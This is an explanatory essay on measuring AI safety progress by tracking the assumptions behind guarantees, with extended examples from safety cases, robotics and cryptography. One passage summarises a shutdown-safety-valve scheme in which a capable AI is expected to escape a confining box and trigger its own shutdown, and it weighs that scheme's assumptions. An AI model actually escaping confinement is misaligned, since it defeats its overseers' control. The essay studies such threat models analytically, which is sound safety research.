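# Tracking the assumptions behind AI safety guarantees as a measure of progress

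## The proposal, and what an assumption is

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system has a stated property, either always or with at least a stated probability. Cryptographers give guarantees about encryption schemes, and engineers give them about aircraft software and control systems. AI developers have begun to argue for guarantees in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. All these guarantees rest on assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for the guarantee to apply but that the argument does not itself establish. A proof that a program never crashes may assume that the processor works as its manual describes, in which case a processor flaw can still crash the program even if the proof has no errors.

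Because AI safety guarantees depend on assumptions, researchers could measure progress in the field by listing each guarantee's assumptions and checking over the years whether anyone has weakened them, proved them or found better evidence for them.

The user fvncc proposed tracking assumptions in a table, in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk. Each row is an approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and each column is an assumption that some approach needs. Approaches would rank by how well grounded their assumptions are overall. Progress would come from improving the arguments to "replace broad assumptions with more grounded ones".

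The comment appeared under Quinn's post *speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*. Quinn, a programmer with four years' experience of proof assistants (programs that check every step of a formal proof), warned alignment researchers against formal verification, which means writing a specification and then proving that a program meets it. Among other complaints, Quinn argued that the gap between the world and the specification is a bigger problem than the gap between the specification and the program, and that no specification language with usable tools can express the properties people care about, such as an AI not deceiving them.

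fvncc had first suggested putting the implicit assumptions of all current alignment proposals into a proof assistant, if only as a teaching aid. A reply in the thread was cool about this. Most work in a field without settled foundations happens at the implicit stage, before anyone can state the premises, and once someone has stated them the software is no help in judging them: "Formal methods do not second guess assumptions." A proof assistant takes whatever premises its user enters and checks only what follows from them.

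fvncc answered with the table and gave an example assumption, that pure self-supervised learning does not exhibit strategic behaviour. In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict one part of its data from another, as when a language model predicts the next word. The model would be behaving strategically if it shaped its predictions to bring about some later outcome. fvncc thought the assumption was almost certainly unjustifiable in the real world, but a good starting point for reasoning about other schemes. In a later comment, fvncc also dropped the proof assistant, since the main argument of each approach in ordinary language would be enough.

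The reply was right about proof assistants, but that point is a weak objection to the table. The table lists premises so that people can see what they would have to dispute or test, and nobody expects it to certify them. The remark about implicit work is a stronger objection, because the table has no column for a premise that nobody has stated.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) contains what could be one row of such a table. The scheme gives an AI the goal of being shut down and confines it to an inner box, so that an AI able to escape will do so, press the shutdown button and thereby warn its makers. An informal theorem concludes that developers will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. It needs four assumptions:

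- a certain level of capability is enough to break out of the inner box;
- developers will try out an AI that is above this level but below the dangerous one, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger;
- that AI will choose to break out at once and press the button;
- developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The paper concedes that these assumptions are "rather strong". They are also very different in kind. Tests of the box bear on one of them, while the last is a prediction about what companies and governments will do under competition, which no experiment on the AI would settle.

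How an assumption gets onto the list also matters. In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published its own list, *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, of six premises that scientists usually take for granted and that alignment may violate. These include the premises that the problem has known bounds, that researchers can safely try again after a failure, and that they can study the system apart from its surroundings. The post warns in particular against assuming a bound on an AI's abilities just because the bound makes a proof work. It calls such an assumption "not an argument, just a wish" unless there is a plan to show that the bound holds or to enforce it.

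### From the model to the machine

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) gives a more exact form of Quinn's gap between world and specification. It surveys 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and robots whose software acts on the physical world. Its definitions refer to a real system *w*, its operating environment *e*, a model *m* of the system, and the artefacts *x*, such as training data, that the system's designers used beforehand.

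An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of the model and the artefacts. A mathematician can prove it without going near a machine. An operational guarantee, G, is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its real environment. An assumption, A, is a condition on all four ingredients together, which Li and colleagues write as *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*). With "⊨" for "satisfies", the three fit together like this:

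(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) and (*u* ⊨ A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ G)

If the model has the property and the assumptions hold, the real system also has the property. One example of an assumption is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the data the machine receives in operation follow the same statistical pattern as the data its designers used for training and calibration. This assumption relates *w* and *e* to *m* and *x*, and a statistical test can show that it is false.

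Li and colleagues require every assumption to be satisfiable and falsifiable, meaning that some configurations meet it and others violate it. They therefore excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey, because no observation could contradict them. A table of alignment assumptions would need the same filter. "The model has good values" would hardly qualify until someone specified what would count as evidence against it.

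The arrow in the formula runs only from the assumptions to the guarantee. An assumption is therefore necessary for the argument that supports the guarantee, though Li and colleagues call it a necessary condition for the guarantee itself. If an assumption is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to believe the guarantee, but the guarantee may still hold. For example, a robot whose sensor is worse than its designers assumed may still never hit anyone.

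Software engineers have used a similar formula for decades. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the framework behind it in 1997, and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach it with a traffic light in their university lecture slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*. The specification S is that the lights for crossing directions are never green at the same time. The requirement R is that crossing traffic does not collide. S alone does not guarantee R, because drivers can ignore a red light. The argument also needs domain knowledge D, which here is that drivers obey the law and that their cars work. D and S together entail R.

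Godfrey and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on working hardware and an uninterrupted power supply, which D did not mention. These are hidden premises, meaning that the guarantee needs them but nobody had written them down. Once someone writes one down, engineers can decide what to do about it. They may ignore power cuts where these are rare. Where they are common, engineers can add a battery that keeps the lights flashing red in all directions, which turns the junction into an all-way stop.

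The slides also include an exercise in making D, the assumption that drivers obey the law, unnecessary. Steel walls could rise out of the road on red, or the light could control the cars by radio. Either device would discharge the assumption, which means removing it from the set by making the argument independent of it. The power and the hardware would still have to work, and steel walls would place much greater demands on both than lamps do.

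### Comparing two assumption sets

We can think of an assumption as a region in the space of possible situations. The assumption is true inside the region and false outside it. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach for machines controlled by neural networks. Several assumptions are all true only where their regions overlap. An assumption B is weaker than A if A implies B but B does not imply A, so B's region contains all of A's and more. A weaker assumption is better because the guarantee then covers more situations.

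Take a warehouse robot that must never travel faster than 1.5 metres per second. Three methods promise this.

| Method | What limits the speed | What it assumes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The controller holds the measured speed at or below 1.4 m/s | Sensor error is at most 0.1 m/s | True speed is at most 1.5 m/s |
| Q | The controller holds the measured speed at or below 1.3 m/s | Sensor error is at most 0.2 m/s | True speed is at most 1.5 m/s |
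| R | A gearbox caps how fast the wheels can turn | The wheels have the diameter the designers planned for | True speed is at most 1.5 m/s |

The true speed cannot exceed the measured speed plus the error, so the bound is 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 m/s for P and 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5 m/s for Q. Any sensor that satisfies P's assumption also satisfies Q's, but a sensor that is sometimes wrong by 0.15 m/s satisfies only Q's. If the two methods' other assumptions are the same, Q has the weaker assumption set, and moving from P to Q is progress of the kind fvncc had in mind. However, Q's robot has to drive more slowly, which a table of assumptions would not show.

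R does not fit into this ranking. Its argument still holds if the sensor breaks, but fails if a mechanic fits larger wheels, even if the sensor is untouched. Neither assumption implies the other, so the two are incomparable. Incomparable assumptions are common in practice. Many guarantees cover only certain starting conditions, and Li and colleagues observe that two methods both called "robust" can cover operating regions that don't overlap.

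Assumptions can also be compared by the evidence for them. If one warehouse has twenty years of maintenance records showing that nobody ever fitted the wrong wheels, while the speed sensor is a new product, R's assumption is better supported than Q's, though it is not logically weaker. An assumption can also gain support over time without a change in wording. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) works through a safety argument in which one assumption receives full belief, then partial belief (0.6 for, 0.3 against, 0.1 undecided), then total disbelief. Confidence in the top claim falls as belief in the assumption falls, while the text of the argument stays the same. A table that recorded only the wording would not show progress that comes from better evidence.

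A logically weaker assumption is true whenever the stronger one is, so it is at least as probable. For example, evidence that the sensor error stays below 0.1 m/s is also evidence that it stays below 0.2 m/s. When neither assumption implies the other, there is no such rule, and someone has to weigh the evidence for each.

All of this holds only if the guarantee stays the same. Suppose the makers of method P announce that they now need only Q's assumption, a sensor error of at most 0.2 m/s, and have changed nothing in the robot. The announcement can be true, but the guarantee is now weaker, because a measured speed of 1.4 m/s plus an error of 0.2 m/s allows an actual speed of 1.6 m/s. Anyone who read only the assumptions would mistake this for progress.

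*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) contains an example of this trade in AI safety. Its main theorem is about safety at every step of a predictor's training, and a simpler result is about safety in the limit of endless training. The limit result assumes that the predictor's answers approach those of an ideal reasoner with the same data, and that a guardrail built on the ideal answers would be safe enough. The main theorem needs a further structural condition, because a predictor might pass through dangerous intermediate stages before it becomes accurate. The paper offers the limit result as a fallback for readers who doubt this condition. The fallback requires fewer assumptions but gives no protection against the dangerous intermediate stages, which matters because every deployed predictor has had only a finite amount of training.

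Computer scientists who build systems out of components describe each component by a contract, a pair of assumptions and guarantees, and have a rule for comparing contracts that covers both. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) says that one contract refines another if its guarantees are stricter and its assumptions more relaxed. In the set notation of *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), the refining contract accepts every behaviour of the environment that the old one accepted, and possibly more, and allows no behaviour of the component that the old one ruled out. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) notes that such a contract is harder to meet. The ordering is only partial. For example, P's robot under Q's assumption accepts more sensors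 but guarantees less than the original P, so the rule does not rank the two. If two contracts have the same guarantee, only their assumptions are left to compare.

A set of assumptions can also be worthless because its members contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines an argument as deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so every argument from them is valid, whatever its conclusion. Suppose a safety argument assumes on one page that the sensor error is always at most 0.1 m/s, and on another that it is always at least 0.3 m/s. It follows that the robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s, but also that it sometimes does. Similarly, a component automatically satisfies its contract when the contract's assumptions are false.

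The test that Li and colleagues apply to single assumptions does not catch this conflict, because each of the two sensor claims can be true on its own. The simplest way to check the whole set is to describe one situation in which every assumption on the list is true. A list can pass this check and still be unrealistic. Ruchkin and colleagues mention a proof that holds only with zero measurement noise. That assumption is not contradictory, but a monitor watching a real machine would almost always report that the proof does not apply.

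### Counting assumptions and adding up doubts

The number of assumptions in each row of such a table is a bad statistic, because it depends on how the assumptions are divided. Suppose method Q assumes that the software runs as written, the brakes respond, and the sensor error stays within 0.2 m/s. An editor could merge the first two assumptions into one line, which would reduce the count from three to two, but the guarantee would still cover the same situations and could fail in the same ways. The editor could also split the sensor assumption into seven, one for each day of the week, which would raise the count without changing the guarantee.

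Probabilities work better. Suppose the software assumption has a 1% chance of failing over a year in service, the brake assumption 2% and the sensor assumption 5%. If the argument is valid, the robot can break the speed limit only if at least one of the three fails. The chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances, 8%, so the guarantee holds for the year with probability at least 92%.

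The 92% floor holds however the failures are related. If they never occur together, the chance that all three assumptions hold is exactly 92%. If they are independent, it is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92.2%. If the software and the brakes fail only when the sensor also fails, it is 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general theorem to Patrick Suppes in 1966: the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, no tighter limit is possible without further information. If the premises contradict each other and their probabilities are coherent, their uncertainties add up to at least 100%, so the floor drops to zero.

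People who write safety cases use the same rule and call it "sum of doubts". *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto of a method for building such cases, describes it as sound though often highly conservative. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a small piece of an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. The piece had seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each, since a total doubt of 5% leaves only 0.7% per component. With lower numbers (60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims), the bound fell below zero, so it gave no assurance. The paper mistakenly lists independence among the conditions of the bound. Only the rival method of multiplying the probabilities needs it, and that method gave 20% for the same inputs.

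It is harder to say where the individual percentages would come from. Ruchkin and colleagues estimate them while the machine is running, using monitors that check for signs that an assumption has failed. Their combined estimates predicted safety violations in two case studies, a simple car-control problem and an underwater vehicle. No such monitor exists for assumptions about an AI's motives or a company's future conduct. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as an expert panel, and the researchers still found it challenging to put numbers on confidence.

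Redundancy can add assumptions without weakening a guarantee. If Q's robot is given R's gearbox, the list grows from three assumptions to four, but the guarantee is at least as firm as before because the speed limit holds if either argument does. If the wheel assumption has a 6% chance of failing, the chance that both arguments fail is at most 6%, and it is below half a percent if they fail independently. Correlation between failures is harmful here, because a backup that fails whenever the main system does adds nothing. This is a concern in alignment, where the Conjecture post describes a "vicious synergy" in which the failure of one assumption undermines another. For example, without a bound on the damage from a first failure, nobody can count on a second try.

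The 92% also depends on the list being complete. If the robot needs a fourth condition that nobody wrote down, such as never being towed behind a forklift, and this condition fails in one year out of ten, then the floor is 82%, even though the three figures on the list are unchanged.

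## Cryptography: ranking and reducing hardness assumptions

Cryptographers have compared and weakened the assumptions behind their guarantees since the 1970s, so their field is a good first test of fvncc's proposal. A typical guarantee is that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can read an encrypted message or forge a signature. Nearly every such guarantee needs a hardness assumption, the unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given computational problem. The one-time pad is one of the few exceptions, but it uses up a random key as long as the message. Designers have to assume hardness because, as Naor observed in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), complexity theory cannot yet prove it.

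### Security proofs as reductions

A security proof in cryptography is usually a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. A function that Michael Rabin published in 1979 gives a short example. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. The function squares its input and keeps the remainder after division by N. Breaking it means finding an input that produces a given remainder.

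Anyone who owned a machine that finds these roots could use it to factor N. The owner picks a secret number r at random, squares it and gives the machine only the remainder. A typical remainder has four square roots, which come in two pairs: r and N − r, and s and N − s. The remainder doesn't show which root the owner started from, so half the time the machine returns s or N − s. When it does, the greatest common divisor of N and the difference between that root and r is one of the secret primes. With N = 77 and r = 10, the machine receives 23, because 100 = 77 + 23. If it returns 45, the difference is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7. If it returns 10 or 67, the owner learns nothing and tries again with a new r.

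An efficient attack on Rabin's function would therefore give an efficient factoring algorithm, so if factoring is hard, no such attack exists. The theorem has the form Naor describes, "either the system is secure or the assumption is false". If someone found a fast way to factor, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer provide any assurance of security.

The reduction also applies only to one kind of attack. If the key's owner agrees to compute roots of numbers that strangers send, a stranger can use the owner in place of the machine and factor N by the same steps. A security definition therefore has to state what access the attacker has and what counts as a break. Naor adds that attackers also measure a device's power consumption or timing, which the usual mathematical definitions leave out.

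### Naor's classes: what it would cost to refute an assumption

Naor's paper opens with a conversation between two cryptographers. Alice has designed a signature scheme with very short signatures, and Bob asks what assumption its security relies on. She answers that attackers cannot forge a new signature even after seeing many. Bob worries that this may be no weaker than assuming the scheme is secure.

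Naor proposed sorting assumptions into classes by how easily someone could show that they are false. Under such an assumption, no attacker working within time t succeeds on a problem of size n with probability better than ε. To test the assumption, its designer publishes a challenge that people can solve if the assumption is false, and then checks the answers. The classes differ in how much work it takes to publish the challenge and check the answers.

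| Class | Work needed to set the challenge and check answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Grows with n and with the logarithm of 1/ε | Factoring |
| Falsifiable | May grow with 1/ε itself | RSA |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Checking may also take as long as the solver's program runs | Difference RSA |
| None of these | No known way to check | Knowledge of exponent |

The factoring assumption is that nobody can recover two random primes from their product. Suppose ε is one in a million. An algorithm that factors only two numbers in a million would refute the assumption, but it would almost certainly fail on any single number the designer published. Publishing millions of numbers would solve this, but the challenge would be very long. Naor proposes publishing a short mathematical condition that a huge set of numbers satisfies, and asking for any two primes whose product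 satisfies it. The length of this challenge grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, which is about 20 in base 2 for this example.

The RSA problem is to find a number whose e-th power leaves a given remainder after division by N. Anyone who can factor N can solve it, so if RSA is hard, factoring is hard too. That makes the hardness of factoring the safer assumption. The short challenge for factoring relies on the solver's answer to prove that the number was a product of two primes. An RSA answer leaves N unfactored, so the short challenge does not work for RSA, and the designer has to generate and publish about 1/ε separate problems instead.

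In difference RSA, the attacker has to find two numbers whose e-th powers differ by a given amount. The attacker may first ask for many example pairs, choosing one number in each. A fixed challenge can't include these examples because they depend on the attacker's choices, so the designer can only run the attacker's program and supply the examples it requests.

The knowledge-of-exponent assumption concerns programs that take two numbers g and h in a suitable group and output gᶻ and hᶻ for some z. The only conceivable way to do this is to choose z first. The assumption is that for every such program, another program outputs the same pairs together with z. To refute it, someone would have to present a program of the first kind and show that no corresponding program also outputs z, and Naor saw no way to check such a claim.

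Li and colleagues asked only whether an assumption is falsifiable. Naor's classes also consider how efficiently it can be tested, which is separate from its logical strength. If A implies B, an efficient challenge for A does not give one for B, because solving A's challenge refutes A, but B may still hold. Naor also warns that the classes ignore an assumption's history, although a public challenge that stays unsolved for years would add to that history.

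### Assumptions that restate the guarantee

Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) raised Bob's worry again in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complaining of a sharp increase in new assumptions that were complex, hard to interpret and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that used them. Requiring assumptions to be falsifiable does not exclude these. Under Naor's classification, "this signature scheme is unforgeable" is somewhat falsifiable, because a referee can run a supposed forger and see whether it succeeds. A designer could simply assume that the scheme is unforgeable and then prove it secure in one line.

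Goldwasser and Kalai's governing principle is that hardness assumptions should be independent of the constructions that use them. They accept two forms, search assumptions and decision assumptions. A search assumption consists of one efficient procedure that generates random problems and another that checks answers, and states that no efficient algorithm finds acceptable answers with more than negligible probability. Factoring and RSA both fit this form. A decision assumption consists of two efficient procedures that each generate random samples, and states that no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure a sample came from noticeably better than by guessing. Neither form lets the attacker ask questions along the way, so the difference RSA assumption does not qualify. The knowledge of exponent assumption also fits neither form.

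Yet a designer can write some schemes' own security as an assumption in the permitted form. For example, suppose a public-key scheme encrypts a single bit. One procedure outputs a fresh public key with an encryption of 0, and the other outputs a fresh public key with an encryption of 1. The claim that nobody can tell the two outputs apart is a decision assumption, and it is also the definition of the scheme's security against an eavesdropper. Even when an assumption has the permitted form, someone still has to judge whether anyone has studied the problem for reasons unrelated to the scheme.

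### Digital signatures: an assumption set reaches its minimum

A digital signature lets anyone who has the signer's public key check that a message came from the signer. The standard guarantee is that a forger who can obtain signatures on messages of their choice still cannot sign any other message. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest defined this guarantee in the 1980s and built the first scheme to meet it. By 1990, three further papers had reduced what it needs. Rompel (1990), in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, summarises the sequence and completes it:

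- Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest assumed claw-free pairs. These are two permutations (functions that rearrange a set) for which nobody can efficiently find an input to each that gives the same output.
- Mihir Bellare and Micali needed only a trapdoor permutation, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret.
- Moni Naor and Moti Yung needed only a one-way permutation, which is hard to reverse and need not have a secret shortcut.
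- Rompel needed only a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and may send many inputs to the same output.

The later schemes build on an idea of Leslie Lamport's. For each bit of a future message, the signer publishes two outputs of a one-way function f. To sign a 0, the signer reveals the input behind the first output, and to sign a 1, the input behind the second. This uses up the published values, so the signer must also sign a fresh set for next time. The fresh set is too long for the old set to sign, so Naor and Yung had the signer compress it with a hash function and sign the short result.

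An attacker who chooses an input x and then receives a hash function picked at random from a family must be unable to find a second input with the same output as x. The construction applies a one-way permutation, then a simple random function that shortens the result by one bit. The permutation never sends two inputs to the same output, so every collision arises in the shortening step, and an attacker who found a second input with the same output as x could reverse the permutation.

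An arbitrary one-way function may have collisions that are easy to find. Rompel's example is a function that takes a pair (x, y), scrambles x and ignores y. It is hard to reverse, but anyone can produce a collision by changing y. Most of Rompel's paper is a series of constructions that turn such a function into one where some collisions are hard to find, then most, then all.

The assumption can't be weakened further, because signatures themselves imply one-way functions. Rompel's short proof treats the program that generates a signer's keys as a function from its random input to the public key. Anyone who could reverse this function could take any public key, find random bits that lead to it, and run the program on them to get a secret key that produces valid signatures. The scheme would then be insecure, so if any secure signature scheme exists, a one-way function exists as well. Many other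 tools need the same assumption and no more. Barak (2017), in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, lists pseudorandom generators, message authentication and commitment schemes among them, and Branco and Malavolta (2025), in *Threshold Signatures from One-Way Functions*, added signatures that a group can issue only if enough of its members take part.

Cryptographers judge which of two assumptions is weaker by the constructions they know, so "weaker" has a slightly different sense here from the logical one. A trapdoor permutation is already a one-way function, but nobody knows how to turn an arbitrary one-way function into a trapdoor permutation. The existence of one-way functions therefore counts as the weaker assumption, though nobody can prove that it doesn't imply the existence of trapdoor permutations, since both may exist.

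The last step made the construction much less efficient. According to *Non-Adaptive Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions*, by Mao, Mazor and Zhang, a hash function of Naor and Yung's kind needs to call the underlying function only once if that function is one-to-one. For an arbitrary one-way function with n-bit inputs, the best earlier construction needed about n¹³ calls, and theirs needs about n⁹. For n = 128, ignoring constant factors, n⁹ is about nine billion billion. Rompel's construction also needed keys about n¹² bits long, and *Inaccessible Entropy II* (2021) describes an improvement to about n⁷, which is still far from practical. Signature schemes in everyday use therefore rely on stronger assumptions than they need in theory, much as method P assumed a better sensor so that its warehouse robot could drive faster.

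Katz and Koo (2005), in *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions*, found a number of errors in Rompel's published arguments and wrote what was, as far as they knew, the first complete proof. The theorem was still correct, but for fifteen years anyone keeping a table of assumptions would have entered "one-way functions suffice" on the basis of a flawed proof.

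### Program obfuscation: an assumption set gains support

An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. The usual goal is indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size always produce the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. This modest-sounding definition has had many uses in cryptography.

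The first candidate obfuscator for general programs, from 2013, used multilinear maps, as Wichs and Zirdelis recount in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*. A multilinear map of degree d lets people evaluate a polynomial of degree d on hidden numbers and learn only whether the result is zero. Cryptographers had long used maps of degree two, called bilinear maps. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation Without Multilinear Maps* (Ananth, Jain and Sahai, 2018) described the security of candidate maps above degree two as poorly understood. Several of the assumptions about them turned out to be false. CLT13 was one widely used candidate map. *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13* showed how to recover its secret parameters in polynomial time from an obfuscated program that always outputs zero. The attack extends to other programs and left almost all single-input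 obfuscators built on CLT13 insecure.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, observed that every earlier construction had needed a new assumption that somebody had made up for the purpose. They replaced these with four assumptions that other people had introduced for other reasons:

| Assumption | What it states | Record in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
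| SXDH | In two groups joined by a bilinear map, a person who sees gˣ and gʸ cannot tell gˣʸ from a random element | In use since 2005 |
| LWE (learning with errors) | Linear equations with a small random error in each look random | Stated in 2005; follows from the worst-case hardness of lattice problems |
| LPN (learning parity with noise), over large fields | Linear equations look random if a few of them have errors of any size | Rooted in coding theory of the 1950s; stated in this form in 2009 |
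| Local pseudorandom generators | A function can stretch a short random string into a longer random-looking one even if each output bit depends on only a few input bits | Proposed for cryptography in 2000 |

None of these four assumptions follows logically from the old multilinear-map assumptions, and the number of assumptions rose. But the new ones had more evidence behind them, because people had attacked the four problems for years for reasons unrelated to obfuscation, which is the independence that Goldwasser and Kalai wanted.

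Jain, Lin and Sahai removed LWE in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over Fp, DLIN, and PRGs in NC0* (2022). The remaining assumptions were LPN, local generators and DLIN, another assumption about bilinear maps. This set is strictly weaker than the earlier one if the earlier theorem is stated with DLIN, as it is in the 2022 paper. The paper also raises the question of which minimal sets of well-studied assumptions are enough, and notes that there may be several. Ragavan presents a different set of three in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants*, with a second variant of LPN replacing the local generators.

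All these theorems need subexponential security, meaning that the assumption must hold even against attackers who can take 2^(λᶜ) steps, where λ sets the scheme's strength and c is some positive constant. Since c may be small, an algorithm that beats exponential time does not necessarily refute the assumption. Jain and colleagues note that the best known attacks on their version of LPN already run in subexponential time.

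The assumptions still had a good reputation in the middle of 2026. *Obfuscation* (vitalik.eth, 2026), a post on the blog of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, calls them reasonable; Jain was among its reviewers. Unlike LWE, LPN still lacks a proof that typical cases are as hard as the worst ones. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a central open question. Earlier proofs covered only cases in which nearly half the equations are wrong, which is too noisy for public-key encryption. The paper gives a partial result: an efficient LPN solver would yield two algorithms, and for every code of the right size, at least one of them would succeed. The first would correct random errors in the code, and the second would tell noisy codewords of a related code from random strings. This result is about arithmetic with zeros and ones,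 while the obfuscation theorems also need LPN over large fields.

The bilinear-map assumptions are in a worse position. A large quantum computer would break them by running Shor's algorithm, which computes discrete logarithms efficiently. The attacks on lattice schemes that AI models found in 2026, covered in the next section, matter less here because the 2022 construction uses no lattice assumption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Torpey (2026), in *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws*, the companies had not named the algorithms by the following day. Outsiders who maintain a list of assumptions therefore can't tell which rows to change, and evidence against an assumption may exist for some time before the public list reflects it.

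Obfuscation is still impractical, even though its assumptions are now better supported. vitalik.eth estimates that the well-founded schemes have running times above λ¹⁰, which is at least 10²⁰ because λ is usually 100 or 120. Faster designs rely on riskier assumptions. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (vitalik.eth, 2026) describes one of them, diamond iO, which makes "braver" assumptions and is still too slow to run. Another, local mixing, repeatedly swaps small pieces of a circuit for equivalent ones. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (vitalik.eth, 2026) compares it to hash function design, where there is no reduction to a well-structured mathematical problem and confidence comes from years of failed attacks.

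### Limits on how far assumptions can weaken

Researchers have not been able to reduce the assumptions behind public-key encryption as they did for signatures. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Barak counts only two well-studied families of problems that support it: an algebraic one, which includes factoring and discrete logarithms, and one built on lattices and error-correcting codes. One-way functions have a much wider range of candidates, many with no special structure.

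Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 why this gap is hard to close. Their theorem covers black-box constructions, which use a one-way function only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, and whose proofs treat the attacker the same way. Barak explains that even an ideal one-way function does not allow a black-box proof that two strangers can safely agree on a secret key. If the honest parties spend n steps, an eavesdropper can find the key in about n⁶. Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later reduced this to about n², which matches the security of a protocol Ralph Merkle devised in 1974 and so cannot be reduced further. If the honest parties spend a million steps, the eavesdropper needs only about a trillion, far too few for security.

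In 2011, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved a different kind of limit, on short non-interactive proofs for general statements, in which the prover sends one message much shorter than the evidence behind it. Under a plausible hardness condition, no black-box reduction can derive the security of such proofs from any falsifiable assumption, unless that assumption is already false. They counted an assumption as falsifiable if an efficient referee can play a game against the attacker and decide who won, a definition similar to Naor's. Designers who want these proofs must therefore either accept a harder-to-test assumption or prove security without a black-box reduction.

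Both theorems rule out particular methods but leave open whether others could reach the same goals. Branco and Malavolta's group signatures, for example, are not black-box because they use the one-way function's code. In 2024 Brent Waters and David Wu built short proofs from obfuscation by assuming subexponential security, which lets the reduction run longer than Gentry and Wichs's theorem covers. A table of assumptions would need a separate entry for each limit on weakening them, with the conditions under which the limit applies.

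### What a reduction is worth in practice

In 2004 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes published *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, a critique of the practice. They complained that many reductions are loose. Suppose a reduction turns an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps into an algorithm that solves the hard problem in 2¹⁴⁰ steps. If the best known algorithm for that problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the attack would not lead to a faster one, so the proof gives no assurance for a system of that size. They also objected to contrived assumptions and to people trusting proofs that few have checked. Their example was OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it with a security argument in 1994, and it entered industry standards before Victor Shoup found a gap in the argument in 2001. Other researchers soon repaired the result for RSA, with a looser reduction.

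Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the critique rested on philosophical mistakes and misunderstood the purpose of theoretical research. In the 1990s, Bellare and Rogaway had already proposed the more practical answer of stating the loss in each theorem as a number, so that users can compensate with longer keys. This answers the complaint about loose reductions where longer keys are practical, but it does not help with faulty proofs, which have kept appearing. Jain and colleagues mention in their 2022 paper that several earlier arguments for strengthening encryption schemes had misapplied the same lemma.

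Goldreich returned to the subject in *On Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldreich, 2013), asking theorists to name the assumption in every result. He described the field as a graph with arrows from assumptions to the tools that follow from them, and joint arrows where a tool needs several assumptions. The graph is similar to fvncc's table but can also show how the assumptions relate to each other. Goldreich added that the theoretical order need not guide practical choices, which also depend on cost, key sizes and legal liability.

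### The random oracle: a premise that no real system meets

Many practical schemes have proofs only in the random oracle model, which Bellare and Rogaway introduced as a general design method in 1993. In 2003 Naor knew of no discrete-logarithm signature scheme with a proof that avoided this model. The model treats a hash function as a truly random function that everyone can query and nobody can predict before querying. A real hash function is a short public program, so the premise is false for every system in use, and cryptographers hope that the difference does not matter.

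In 1998, Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. But they had designed these schemes to fail, and practitioners could reasonably answer that nobody would build one. In a 2013 essay, Goldreich treated a proof in the random oracle model as a sanity check. He argued that a design that fails even with an ideal hash function is certainly bad, but that theory can establish no more than that. He accepted that such a proof may be the best assurance available at the time for some practical designs.

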